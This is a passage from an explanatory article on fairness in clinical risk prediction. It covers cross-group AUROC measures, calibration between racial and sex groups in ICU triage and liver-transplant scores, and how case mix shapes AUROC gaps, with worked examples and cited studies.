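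The adjustment lowered the overall AUROC only from 0.743 to 0.730, and did not lower it at all in the Framingham data, but overall AUROC is a poor measure of the adjustment's drawbacks. White defendants who did not reoffend now outranked Black reoffenders in 72% of pairs, down from 81%. The original scores were also well calibrated within each race, so a score of 0.50 meant a roughly even chance of reoffending. After the adjustment, a Black defendant with the same chance had a score of 0.59. Treating the same original score differently by race may also be illegal. Kallus and Zhou used the adjustment to illustrate how much the scores would have to change, and doubted that it was the right response to an xAUC difference.

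Later papers have made cross-group order a target. *FairPOT* (2025) defines a score as fair when its two xAUCs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) describes a training method with a broader condition, that every within-group and cross-group AUROC should be close to the overall AUROC.

### When the groups differ in risk

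A score can miss such targets because it is accurate. Suppose half of the patients in group A have a true risk of 10% and half have a risk of 30%. In group B, half have a risk of 30% and half 50%. The score gives every patient exactly their true risk. With 200 patients in each group, the expected outcomes are as follows.

| | Risk 10% | Risk 30% | Risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 cases, 90 non-cases | 30 cases, 70 non-cases | none |
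| Group B | none | 30 cases, 70 non-cases | 50 cases, 50 non-cases |

Group A has 40 cases and group B has 120 non-cases, which makes 4,800 pairs. No case in group A scores higher than any non-case in group B, but they tie when both have a risk of 30%. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 ties, and each counts as half a success, so xAUC(A, B) is 1,050 / 4,800, or about 0.22. For cases in group B against non-cases in group A, the total is 11,750 successes in 12,800 pairs, so xAUC(B, A) is about 0.92.

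This difference of 0.70 is more than three times the one in the COMPAS data, and none of it comes from error in the score. Removing it would also mean reaching fewer cases. If a programme with 100 places ranks patients by their true risk, it gives every place to patients in group B with a 50% risk and reaches 50 cases. If it instead ranked patients relative to their own group, treating a 30% risk in group A like a 50% risk in group B, the xAUCs would be much closer, at 0.67 and 0.59. But half the places would go to patients with a 30% risk, and the programme would reach only 40 cases.

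Kallus and Zhou anticipated this objection. They note that when base rates differ, an xAUC difference is a moral problem only if one thinks that randomly chosen members of each group with the same outcome should face similar chances of a ranking error. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues think they should, appealing to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. They argue that people with comparable need should have comparable chances of getting priority, whatever their group.

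That argument is weakest on what counts as need. A patient in group A who had a 10% risk and then a heart attack turned out to need help as much as any case in group B. But when the hospital drew up its list, that patient looked the same as nine others who would stay well. The list was unfair to group A's cases if need means what happened later, but fair if need means the risk the hospital could have known about. The argument for equal xAUCs is stronger when the hospital could have identified group A's cases by collecting better information but didn't.

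An xAUC difference therefore doesn't prove bias. Adding 1 to group B's scores gives xAUCs of 0.55 and 0.94 whether it distorts accurate scores or corrects scores that understated the group's risk. Men have more heart disease than women in middle age, and Black Americans have more strokes than White Americans, so some of the xAUC differences in the cohort studies probably reflect real differences in risk. Determining how much requires checking calibration in each group.

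The suicide models raise the same difficulty. Coley reported that 10% of Black cases fell in the top tenth of visits by risk score. Under the bell-curve model, this would mean that the average Black case scored about the same as the average non-case in the whole population, for an xAUC of roughly 0.5. An xAUC that low would have revealed the problem that the AUROC gap missed, but it would not have shown whether the model underestimated Black patients' risk or whether their risk was low on average and the model could not pick out the few who would die.

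### One number for each group

The number of xAUCs grows from two for two groups to 20 for five. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a single number for each group instead. Their group-level AUC (gAUC) is the share of pairs of a case and a non-case that are in the right order, counting only pairs with at least one member from the group. The group-level concordance index (gCI) is the equivalent for the C statistic. The researchers applied both measures to PREVENT's predictions of heart attack and stroke for 166,088 US patients, of whom 1.8% had an event.

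| Patients | Within-group AUROC | gAUC | Within-group C statistic | gCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |

Within groups, the AUROC and the C statistic differ by at most 0.016. The group-level measures, gAUC and gCI, also include pairs with patients outside the group, and they give conflicting results. Including these pairs raises the AUROC by 0.15 and lowers the C statistic by 0.05 for patients with public insurance, but it lowers the AUROC and raises the C statistic for Hispanic and Asian patients. A hospital would conclude that PREVENT worked worst for Asian and Hispanic patients if it used gAUC, but best for them if it used gCI.

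Wang, Hong and colleagues do not explain the contradiction, and it is hard to see how it could be real. Both measures compare the same patients using the same scores. The main difference is that gCI accounts for time, so it leaves out pairs in which the patient without an event dropped out of the records before the other patient's event. With so few events, most of the remaining pairs should be the same for both measures.

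One explanation fits all three groups. Public insurance in the United States covers mostly older people and people with low incomes, so these patients probably have higher scores than average. The score should then rank pairs correctly more often when these patients supply the case than when they supply the non-case. One would expect a gAUC of 0.825 if they supplied the case in nearly all the pairs, and a gCI of 0.630 if they supplied the non-case in nearly all of them. If Asian and Hispanic patients tend to have lower scores, the same explanation in reverse accounts for their results. But by definition both measures should include both kinds of pair. A group with many events supplies more than its share of cases, but this would move gAUC and gCI in the same direction. Differences in follow-up could change the balance in gCI a little, but probably not from one extreme to the other. It seems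 more likely that each calculation mostly counted pairs in one direction. Someone could check this in the public code, and until then it would be unwise to judge PREVENT by either column.

Even a correct gAUC cannot show which group is losing places to the other, because the two groups share every cross-group pair and the measure counts a pair the same way whichever patient is the case. Wang, Hong and colleagues regard this way of counting as an advantage because it keeps the measure simple. In the shifted example, the gAUC is 0.76 for both groups, and an auditor would have to go back to the two xAUCs to find out which one is losing places.

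Matos and colleagues advise against xAUC both because its validation is thin and because, in their view, it and similar measures lack a clear motivation or enough detail for people to apply them. The complaint about validation is fair, and the puzzle over gAUC and gCI supports it. The complaint about motivation is less convincing when patients share a list. A programme that ranks two groups together has to compare patients from different groups, and the score that removed two thirds of group A's places would get a perfect result in an audit that reports only AUROC parity. A sensible compromise is to report xAUC in both directions, as a reason to look further, without asking developers to make the two equal.

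### Winning in every group and losing overall

When a hospital chooses between two risk scores, the one with the higher AUROC in every patient group may not have the higher AUROC for all patients together. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove this in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, using a construction simple enough to follow with two groups.

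Suppose that two groups are equally large and have the same base rate. One score orders patients perfectly within each group but places everyone in group B above everyone in group A. Another score has an AUROC of 0.80 within each group and 0.80 between groups, so its overall AUROC is 0.80. Half of all pairs of a case and a non-case come from the same group, and the first score ranks all of these correctly. It also ranks correctly the quarter of pairs with a case from group B and a non-case from group A, but it gets the quarter with a case from group A and a non-case from group B wrong. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.75, which is lower than the second score's even though it ranks patients better within both groups.

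The result depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where 95% of patients belong to one group, few pairs contain patients from different groups, and the same score would have an overall AUROC of 0.95. A developer who tested it there could correctly report that it beat its rival in each group and overall, but a hospital with a more even mix would still be wrong to buy it. Checking every combination of two groups is not enough either. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct an example with three groups in which one score has a higher AUROC than its rival in each group and in every mixture of two groups, but a lower AUROC when all three groups are present in equal numbers.

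They looked for such reversals in data about AI models, not patients. In one test, the groups were four sets of questions that a language model had answered, and the scores were 35 methods for estimating how uncertain the model was. They found 239 pairs of methods in which one was better on all four sets. In 66 of these pairs, the other method was better on some mixture of the sets. Of 62 reversals first found in a separate half of the data, only 13 held up under all three ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. In another test, on distorted photographs in four categories, 15 comparisons had a consistent winner and none of them reversed. Reversals can therefore occur in real data but often don't, and nobody yet knows how common they are among medical scores.

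All 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank within its own set of questions. This gives every group the same distribution of scores, and they prove that a method that then performs better in every group must also perform better in any mixture. However, it discards any information in the scores about differences in risk between groups. In the example with true risks, it would give group A's patients with a 30% risk the same score as group B's patients with a 50% risk.

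### Separate lists

Patients in different groups don't always compete for the same places. If each group has its own list and its own places, adding 1 to every score in group B changes nobody's position. Who gets a place then depends only on how patients rank within their own group, and within-group AUROC covers all of those pairs. Movahhedrad and colleagues similarly consider averaging the AUROCs of separate groups appropriate when people use the rankings only within each group.

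REACH VET ranks veterans separately at each VA facility, so a veteran in Ohio cannot lose a place to one in Texas. An auditor can therefore compare two facilities' AUROCs to check whether the model works equally well at both. But women and men at the same facility share one list, as do Black and White veterans. An auditor who compares those groups also needs to examine the order between them, and should do so within each facility, because a national xAUC would include millions of pairs of veterans who never competed for a place.

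A programme could also create separate lists on purpose, for instance by reserving places for each group. This removes the effect of a shift in scores, but somebody then has to decide how many places each group gets. In the example with true risks, 50 places for each group would reach 40 cases, while 100 places for group B would reach 50. The decision depends on how much risk each group faces and what the programme owes to each, neither of which an AUROC measures.

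## Why calibration between groups still matters on a shared list

Halving every score in the eight-patient table made the percentages wrong but left the list unchanged, because every score shrank by the same proportion. An error that differs between groups moves people up or down the list, so calibration between groups matters even when a score is used only for ranking. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for rationing life support by their AUROCs, because clinicians would use such a score to put patients in order. It also checked whether predictions matched outcomes in each racial group.

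### What a shared score has to mean

A shared list puts patients in order of true risk if a given score means the same risk in every group and a higher score means a higher risk. In symbols, there must be a single increasing function *f* such that

P(case | score = *s*, group = *g*) = *f*(*s*) for every group *g*.

Ordinary calibration is the special case *f*(*s*) = *s*. If the original scores in the table were calibrated, the halved ones would still meet the condition, with *f*(*s*) = 2*s*. The score can also be a total of points instead of a percentage. "True risk" here means the average risk of the patients in a group who share a score, because the score does not distinguish between them.

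Suppose the condition fails because every score in group A is twice the true risk, while group B's scores are accurate. A patient from group A with a score of 30% then ranks above a patient from group B with a score of 25%, even though their true risks are 15% and 25%. The error doesn't change either within-group AUROC, just as adding 1 to every score in group B didn't. PREVENT's calibration errors in Northern California would have a similar but smaller effect on a shared list, moving Asian patients up and Black patients down.

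A programme does not need calibration between groups at every score if it knows where its list will stop. If higher scores mean higher risk within each group, and the score at the capacity cut means the same risk in both groups, then everyone above the cut has a risk at least as high as everyone below it. This holds even if scores elsewhere on the list mean different risks in the two groups.

A score can have a high AUROC in a group and still underestimate that group's risk near a cutoff. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) gives an example from Stanford's hospitals, where researchers tested a points score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. The score's C statistic was highest among Hispanic patients, at 0.73. But among patients who scored too low for blood thinners under a 2014 guideline, Hispanic patients had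 the highest rate of stroke (3.3%), because those with a score of 1 had an unexpectedly high risk.

### Intensive-care triage

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US hospitals feared running out of ventilators and intensive-care beds. States published or revised crisis standards of care, which set out whom to treat first in a shortage. Most of these plans relied on SOFA (the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which scores the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 points each. Patients with fewer points go first, so a score that exaggerates a group's risk of death moves its members down the list.

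Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested SOFA and two more detailed scores, APACHE IVa and OASIS, on the records of 166,751 intensive-care patients. The records date from 2001 to 2015, before COVID-19. APACHE IVa and OASIS estimate the probability of dying in hospital, so the researchers could divide actual deaths by predicted deaths.

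| Patients | APACHE IVa: AUROC | APACHE IVa: observed deaths / predicted deaths | OASIS: AUROC | OASIS: observed deaths / predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| White | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

APACHE IVa had a slightly higher AUROC for Black patients than for White patients. It predicted 14,097 deaths overall, but only 10,562 occurred. Overstating everyone's risk by the same proportion would not have changed the order of patients on the list, but the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.67 for Black patients and 0.76 for White patients, so the score overstated Black patients' risk more.

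If those ratios held at every score, a Black patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of 0.67 × 20% = 13.4%. A White patient with the same true risk would have a predicted risk of 13.4% / 0.76, or about 17.6%. Triage by APACHE IVa would therefore put every White patient with a prediction between 17.6% and 20% ahead of this Black patient, although all of them would be more likely to die.

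The OASIS ratios differ more, even though the AUROCs are within 0.02 of each other. By the same calculation, a Hispanic patient with a prediction of 20% would have the same true risk as an Asian patient with a prediction of about 13.5%.

In practice the ratios varied with severity. Sarkar and colleagues found that the scores were better calibrated among the sickest patients and poorly calibrated for Black and Hispanic patients at mild to moderate severity. The harm would therefore depend on the severity at which the places ran out. The researchers could not explain the pattern, but they suggest chronic illness as a possible cause. The kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, and SOFA assigns points for a high level as a sign of kidney failure. A patient whose creatinine has been high for years can get the same points as one whose kidneys have just failed.

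### How many patients would SOFA misplace?

SOFA gives points instead of percentages, so it doesn't predict a number of deaths that could be compared with the actual number. A shared list still requires that eight points, for example, mean the same risk for a Black patient as for a White patient. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined this in 111,885 intensive-care admissions at 118 US hospitals. They used the same database as Sarkar's APACHE analysis, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

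Miller and colleagues applied three triage systems that group SOFA scores into tiers. The top-priority tier covers scores up to 5 in a system from Pennsylvania, up to 7 in one from New York, and up to 8 in one from Maryland. In the top tier of every system, mortality was 1.1 percentage points lower among Black patients than among White patients. Under the Pennsylvania system, for example, it was 2.7% for Black patients and 3.8% for White patients.

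Mortality by tier is weaker evidence than mortality at equal scores, because patients in the same tier can have different scores. Suppose a score of 1 means a 2% risk of death and a score of 5 means an 8% risk, whatever the patient's race. If 80% of one group in the tier score 1 and the rest score 5, the group's mortality is 3.2%. If half of another group in the tier score 1 and half score 5, its mortality is 5%. Mortality differs between the groups even though each score means the same risk in both.

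That is probably not the main explanation. Black and White patients had similar SOFA scores overall, and Black patients were also less likely to die at most of the individual scores up to 5. The three systems divide the scores at different points, so subtracting one system's counts from another's gives mortality in narrower bands.

| SOFA score | Mortality, White patients | Mortality, Black patients |
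|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12–14 | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| 15 or more | 68.6% | 60.6% |

To estimate how many Black patients triage would wrongly turn away, Miller and colleagues raised the SOFA limit for Black patients by two points. At that limit, the Black patients who qualified had the same mortality as the White patients who qualified, after adjusting for differences between hospitals. In a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets care, the higher limit would qualify another 2,601 admissions of Black patients (15.6% of the total) under Pennsylvania's system, 1,501 under New York's and 1,086 under Maryland's.

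These estimates are probably too high. The method compares average mortality among everyone who qualifies, and Black patients with very low scores bring their group's average down, although they would get care under either limit. The relevant risk for triage is that of the patients competing for the last places. The 2,601 extra admissions had SOFA scores of 6 or 7, and 9.4% of them ended in death. White patients with a score of 5, the last to qualify, probably had a mortality of about 8%, judging by how steeply mortality rises with the score in the table.

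At scores of 6 and 7, the difference between 9.4% and 11.1% equals about two thirds of a SOFA point, not two points. These figures do not adjust for hospital, and doing so could widen the difference. Even so, SOFA seems mostly to have given the same scores to Black and White patients whose risks differed somewhat. Far fewer than 2,601 Black patients would have had a better chance of survival than a White patient who got a place.

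### Scores from a real surge

In spring 2020, six hospitals in the Boston area scored their intensive-care patients in case they had to ration care. They followed a Massachusetts plan that combined SOFA with points for other serious illnesses or, later, for short life expectancy. The hospitals had enough beds and ventilators, so they never used the scores. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) later analysed the scores of 498 patients. The lowest-priority group included 12 of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) and 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). The AUROC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. A calibration test found no significant mismatch in either group, but with so few patients it could have missed one.

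Black patients may have ranked lower because they were sicker. About 72% of them had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients, and 27% died in hospital, compared with 21%, although the difference in deaths could be due to chance. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021), a larger study at Yale's hospitals, leaves the same uncertainty. About 20% of Black patients had a SOFA score of 6 or more, compared with 14% of White patients, but the study did not compare the two groups' death rates at equal scores.

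Hermsen and colleagues compared predictions with deaths during the pandemic at ten hospitals in and around St. Louis, selecting patients so that 90% had COVID-19. A model based on SOFA predicted almost the same mortality for Black patients (13.6%) as for White patients (13.7%). However, 12.0% of Black patients' episodes of life support ended in death or hospice care, compared with 14.5% of White patients' episodes. SOFA also ranked patients badly, with an AUROC of 0.54.

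If Black patients in Boston really were sicker, correcting the score would not have moved them up the list. The question would then be whether triage should aim only to save the most lives when earlier disadvantage has left one group sicker. Riviello and colleagues simulated a lottery as an alternative. Among the 244 patients on ventilators, giving ventilators only to the highest-priority group would have led to the deaths of 76 patients who in fact survived. A lottery for the same number of ventilators would have led to about 88 such deaths, and it did not consistently help any racial group.

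### Newer scores with similar AUROCs

Some fairness studies still rely mainly on AUROC. In *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, Bradley, Wallace and colleagues (2026) tested seven scores at eight hospitals in Louisville, Kentucky. They concluded that most of the scores predict death in hospital equally well for Black and White patients, because only one had significantly different AUROCs, and that one worked better for Black patients. However, among patients classed as severe, Black patients had lower mortality than White patients under all seven scores. Under a score called REA-ICU, mortality was 8.4% for Black patients and 11.4% for White patients. Only that difference was statistically significant, and these are again broad classes, so this is weak evidence that calibration differs between the groups, but the similar AUROCs are no reason to dismiss it.

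SOFA-2, a 2025 update of SOFA, shows the same problem more clearly between women and men. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for both sexes among 64,015 intensive-care patients in Boston. However, women were generally more likely to die than men with the same score. The calibration results imply that their odds of death were about 23% higher. In triage that favours likely survivors, this error would help women by ranking them level with men who were less likely to die.

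### MELD and women waiting for a liver

Liver allocation gives priority to the sickest patients, so an error of this kind puts women at a disadvantage. *Sex Differences in Excess Mortality* describes women as sicker than men with the same MELD score. One cause is again creatinine, which MELD uses as a measure of kidney function. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have the same creatinine level as a man even though her kidneys work less well. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, which covers 25,943 patients in Germany, estimates that this lowers women's scores by a median of one point.

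In July 2023 the United States adopted a new version, MELD 3.0, which limits the effect of creatinine, takes account of the blood protein albumin and gives every woman 1.33 extra points. Like any constant added to one group's scores, these points have no effect on the AUROC within either sex. The overall AUROC also hardly changed. Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) gives a C statistic of 0.869 for the new version and 0.862 for the old one, although the developers reported that the new version eliminated women's disadvantage in access to transplants.

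According to early results from SRTR (2024), the US transplant registry, women's transplant rate rose after the change from 92 to 106 per 100 person-years on the waiting list, while men's stayed at 102. The rate at which women died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 21.0 to 19.8 but was still above the men's rate of 17.7.

Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, conclude that MELD 3.0 has failed to close the survival gap between women and men, but their figures show that the gap narrowed from about 1 percentage point to 0.5 after the change. Estimated survival after 180 days on the list fell from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men.

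Survival on the waiting list is also an indirect test of the score. Women are smaller on average, so many donor livers are too large for them, and men more often receive extra points for liver cancer. Women could therefore die more often on the list even if MELD 3.0 measured their risk correctly. A direct test would compare women and men with the same MELD 3.0 score.

### Correcting the scores

The most direct remedy is recalibration by group. The developer replaces each score with the observed risk of past patients from the same group who had that score:

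new score = P(case | score = *s*, group = *g*).

With the APACHE ratios, this means multiplying Black patients' predictions by 0.67 and White patients' by 0.76. A Black patient's prediction falls from 20% to 13.4% and a White patient's from 18% to 13.7%, so the Black patient now has the lower prediction and goes first. As long as higher scores mean higher risk in each group, both within-group AUROCs stay the same, so an auditor who compares only those will miss both the original error and the correction.

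Recalibration requires data on many past outcomes. Only 169 Asian patients died in the APACHE data, too few to estimate the risk reliably at each score. Recalibration also requires knowing each patient's group. In the SOFA-2 study, 14% of patients had no recorded race or ethnicity, and their mortality was about twice the average. A hospital that recalibrated their scores would move them down a triage list because their race or ethnicity wasn't recorded.

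Group-specific cutoffs, such as Miller's two extra SOFA points, are a cruder form of the same remedy because they apply one correction at every score, although the size of the error may vary. MELD 3.0 has a similar weakness. Di Napoli and colleagues point out that it gives every woman the same 1.33 points, although shorter women are more likely to die on the waiting list.

Better inputs can reduce the error without using race or sex. Hermsen and colleagues found that each decade of age added as much risk as 2.6 SOFA points. In St. Louis, SOFA alone predicted 13% mortality for patients under 40, of whom 5% died, and 14% for patients over 80, of whom 31% died. Adding age raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62. Black patients tend to become critically ill at younger ages, so the researchers hoped adding age would also correct the racial error, but predicted mortality for Black patients only fell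 from 13.6% to 13.4%, still above the observed 12.0%.

Using race would correct more of the error, but patients of different races with identical test results would then get different scores. Hermsen and colleagues reject this for practical, political and legal reasons, because it would "explicitly prioritize one patient over another by race". The Stanford researchers warn that race is a social category and that adding it to a score could increase bias. But leaving race out does not make a score neutral, since SOFA has never included race and still overestimated Black patients' risk.

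Riviello and colleagues raise the possibility of an "equity weight" or a correction for racism. Recalibration is only meant to rank patients by true risk, whereas an equity weight could move a patient ahead of someone with a better chance of survival, to make up for past disadvantage.

US transplant policy already uses sex openly. In *Reply*, a letter about MELD 3.0, Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe how the transplant network introduced a separate record of a candidate's "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". The case for using sex is stronger than the case for using race in SOFA, because the link between muscle and creatinine explains part of the error. Race probably stands in for conditions that hospitals can measure, such as chronic kidney disease, so it would make more sense for SOFA to distinguish long-standing kidney disease from new kidney failure. But that might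 not remove the whole difference, since Miller and colleagues still found one after adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

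## Why an AUROC gap need not mean a worse model

A score can give every patient exactly the right risk and still have a much lower AUROC in one group than in another, because AUROC depends on the group's make-up, or case mix, as well as the model. It depends most on how widely risk varies within the group. If everyone in a group has a risk of about 30%, chance largely decides who becomes a case, and no score can reliably rank the cases first. Even a crude score can do so when half the group has a very high risk and the other half has almost none.

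### Exact risks, unequal AUROCs

Suppose that groups A and B each have 200 patients with an average risk of 30%. In group A, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half 50%. In group B, half have a risk of 25% and half 35%. The score equals each patient's exact risk. Each group should have 60 cases and 140 non-cases, which makes 8,400 pairs of one case and one non-case.

| | Lower-risk half | Higher-risk half | Pairs in the right order | Tied pairs | Pairs in the wrong order | AUROC |
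|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 cases, 90 non-cases | 50 cases, 50 non-cases | 4,500 | 3,400 | 500 | 0.74 |
| Group B | 25 cases, 75 non-cases | 35 cases, 65 non-cases | 2,625 | 4,150 | 1,625 | 0.56 |

No other ranking based on the same facts would give a higher AUROC in either group. The hospital can only divide each group into a higher-risk half and a lower-risk half, and it knows nothing that separates future cases from non-cases within each half. Ranking the lower-risk half first would give AUROCs of 0.26 and 0.44, and breaking ties within each half at random would leave the original AUROCs unchanged on average.

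The same calculation works for any group with a perfectly calibrated score. Draw two patients at random, with risks *p* and *q*. The chance that the first is a case and the second a non-case is *p*(1 − *q*). Then

AUROC = average of [*w* × *p*(1 − *q*)] / *m*(1 − *m*),

where *w* is 1 if *p* is greater than *q*, ½ if they are equal and 0 if *p* is smaller, and *m* is the group's mean risk. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) derives a formula of this kind from the distribution of risk in a population. In group A, a quarter of the draws put a 50% patient first and a 10% patient second, which contributes ¼ × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.1125. Ties between two 50% patients add 0.03125 and ties between two 10% patients add 0.01125. The total is 0.155, and dividing by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 gives 0.74.

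A little algebra makes the role of spread plainer. Swapping the two patients turns *p*(1 − *q*) into *q*(1 − *p*), and the difference between these is simply *p* − *q*. The formula therefore reduces to

AUROC = ½ + *D* / 4*m*(1 − *m*),

where *D* is the average difference in risk between two randomly drawn patients, ignoring its sign. *D* is 20 percentage points in group A and 5 in group B. If everyone has the same risk, *D* is zero and the AUROC is 0.5, however good the model.

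*Risk prediction for individual patients* reports simulations in which the AUROC was 0.67 when patients' risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and 0.93 when most were near one extreme or the other. For the even spread, *D* is one third and *m* is one half, so the formula also gives 0.83.

Replacing AUROC with another measure of discrimination may not help. One alternative is the average predicted risk of cases minus that of non-cases. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* explains that this difference equals the variance of risk divided by *m*(1 − *m*), so, like AUROC, it depends on the spread of risk. The difference is 0.19 in group A and 0.01 in group B.

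Some audits use the raw gap anyway. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before hospitals adopt them, subtracts the lowest group AUROC from the highest, although it also checks calibration in each group. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) accepts gaps of up to 0.05. The gap between groups A and B is 0.18, so a score that gives every patient the correct risk would fail that test.

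### AUROC by age in intensive care

Age often changes both the level and the spread of risk. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that predicts death in hospital within 30 days from the first six hours of intensive-care records. The audit covered 9,806 patients at a Boston hospital.

| Age | Patients | Mortality | AUROC | Predicted minus actual mortality, percentage points |
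|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.95 | +0.4 |
| 50–64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| 65–79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.88 | −0.5 |
| 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.85 | −0.3 |

Under the bell-curve model, thresholds that flag 10% of survivors in each group would catch about 87% of deaths in the youngest group and 58% in the oldest. The audit identified the oldest group as a concern because its AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure.

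Case mix is a plausible explanation. Younger intensive-care patients probably include many who were never in much danger and a few who were close to death, while age and chronic illness raise the risk of nearly everyone over 80. The model predicted about the right number of deaths in every age group, but this supports the explanation only weakly, since a model can be right on average and wrong at each level of risk. The first six hours of records may also contain less of what determines whether an 85-year-old survives, such as frailty before admission, in which case better information would help.

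High mortality does not lower AUROC by itself. Patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown had a mortality of 16.7%, almost as high as that of the over-80s, but their AUROC was 0.91, the highest of any racial group in the audit. AUROC also does not always fall with age. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* used records from the same hospital, and its readmission model had AUROCs between 0.685 and 0.693 in four age groups from 18 to 85.

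### A higher AUROC for Black patients in Michigan

A model at the University of Michigan predicted which surgical patients would still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after their operation. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 in the data. Researchers usually expect a model to work worse for a small group that gets poorer care. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why this one appeared to work better. A second model, for patients who had not been taking opioids before surgery, had AUROCs of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, but that difference could be due to chance.

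The researchers suspected that the two groups differed in ways that made Black patients easier to rank. To test this, they estimated each patient's propensity score, which here is the probability that the patient was Black, from gender and nearly all the predictors in the two models, including age, pain and other illnesses. They then paired each Black patient in the test data with the one or two White patients who had the closest scores, and recalculated the AUROC without changing the model. The AUROC for White patients rose to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two. The gap shrank from about 0.07 to 0.05 or 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant.

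Ladhania and colleagues conclude that differences between the patients explain much of the gap. The Black patients varied more in pain, illness and predicted risk, and the matched White patients resembled them more closely. But on the point estimates, matching removed less than half of the gap. The gap's loss of statistical significance after matching adds little support for their conclusion, because matching also discarded most of the White patients. With one match each, the 95% confidence interval for White patients was 0.83 to 0.94, which includes both original AUROCs.

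More broadly, the researchers argue that "upstream bias", bias that enters the data before anyone trains a model, may have inflated the AUROC for Black patients. Matching can show that two groups differ, but not why. Unequal care could have left some Black patients with more untreated pain and illness, which would widen the spread of risk. Differences in who has surgery at a large academic hospital or agrees to join its research database could also widen it. The researchers acknowledge this and say their results are consistent with upstream influences but don't prove them. A prescription is also an imperfect record of opioid need, particularly if doctors prescribe less readily to Black patients.

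If risk varies more among Black patients, the model does rank them better, and a programme that used it would find more of their cases, so "inflated" is not quite the right word for their AUROC. But a higher AUROC does not mean that Black patients are better off. After surgery, 26% of them had persistent opioid use, compared with 20% of White patients, and Ladhania and colleagues point out that belonging to a uniformly low-risk group with a low AUROC may be preferable. That is a good reason not to treat a high AUROC as a sign of good health or fair care, but it does not give patients a reason to want their own group's risk ranked less accurately.

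### Gaps that do mean worse service

A narrow spread of predicted risk can itself be a result of poor information. Suppose that group B's patients in fact have the same risks as group A's, half at 10% and half at 50%, and that a blood test tells the two kinds apart. The test is always right in group A but only 62.5% of the time in group B. Among group B's patients with a high-risk result, the average risk is then

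0.625 × 50% + 0.375 × 10% = 35%.

Among those with a low-risk result, the risk is 25%. A calibrated score would again give group B's patients risks of 25% and 35%, with an AUROC of 0.56. An auditor could not tell from the scores and outcomes whether group B's patients really have similar risks or whether the hospital has a bad test for them. If the test is bad, an accurate one would raise the AUROC to 0.74.

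Missing measurements similarly make it harder to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. In Michigan, stress scores were missing for 22% of Black patients and 15% of White patients, and pain scores for 16% and 11%. The first model still ranked Black patients more accurately than White patients, so any loss of accuracy from the missing scores may have been smaller than the effect of a wider spread of risk. A group can therefore have a high AUROC even when complete records would make its predictions more accurate.

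The model itself can also cause a gap. Its predictors may work better for one group than another, as Haroz and colleagues suspected of the billing codes in the Vanderbilt suicide model. Or the developers may have had too few patients from a group to learn which predictors matter for it. In either case, a developer may be able to rank the group's patients better using information already in their records.

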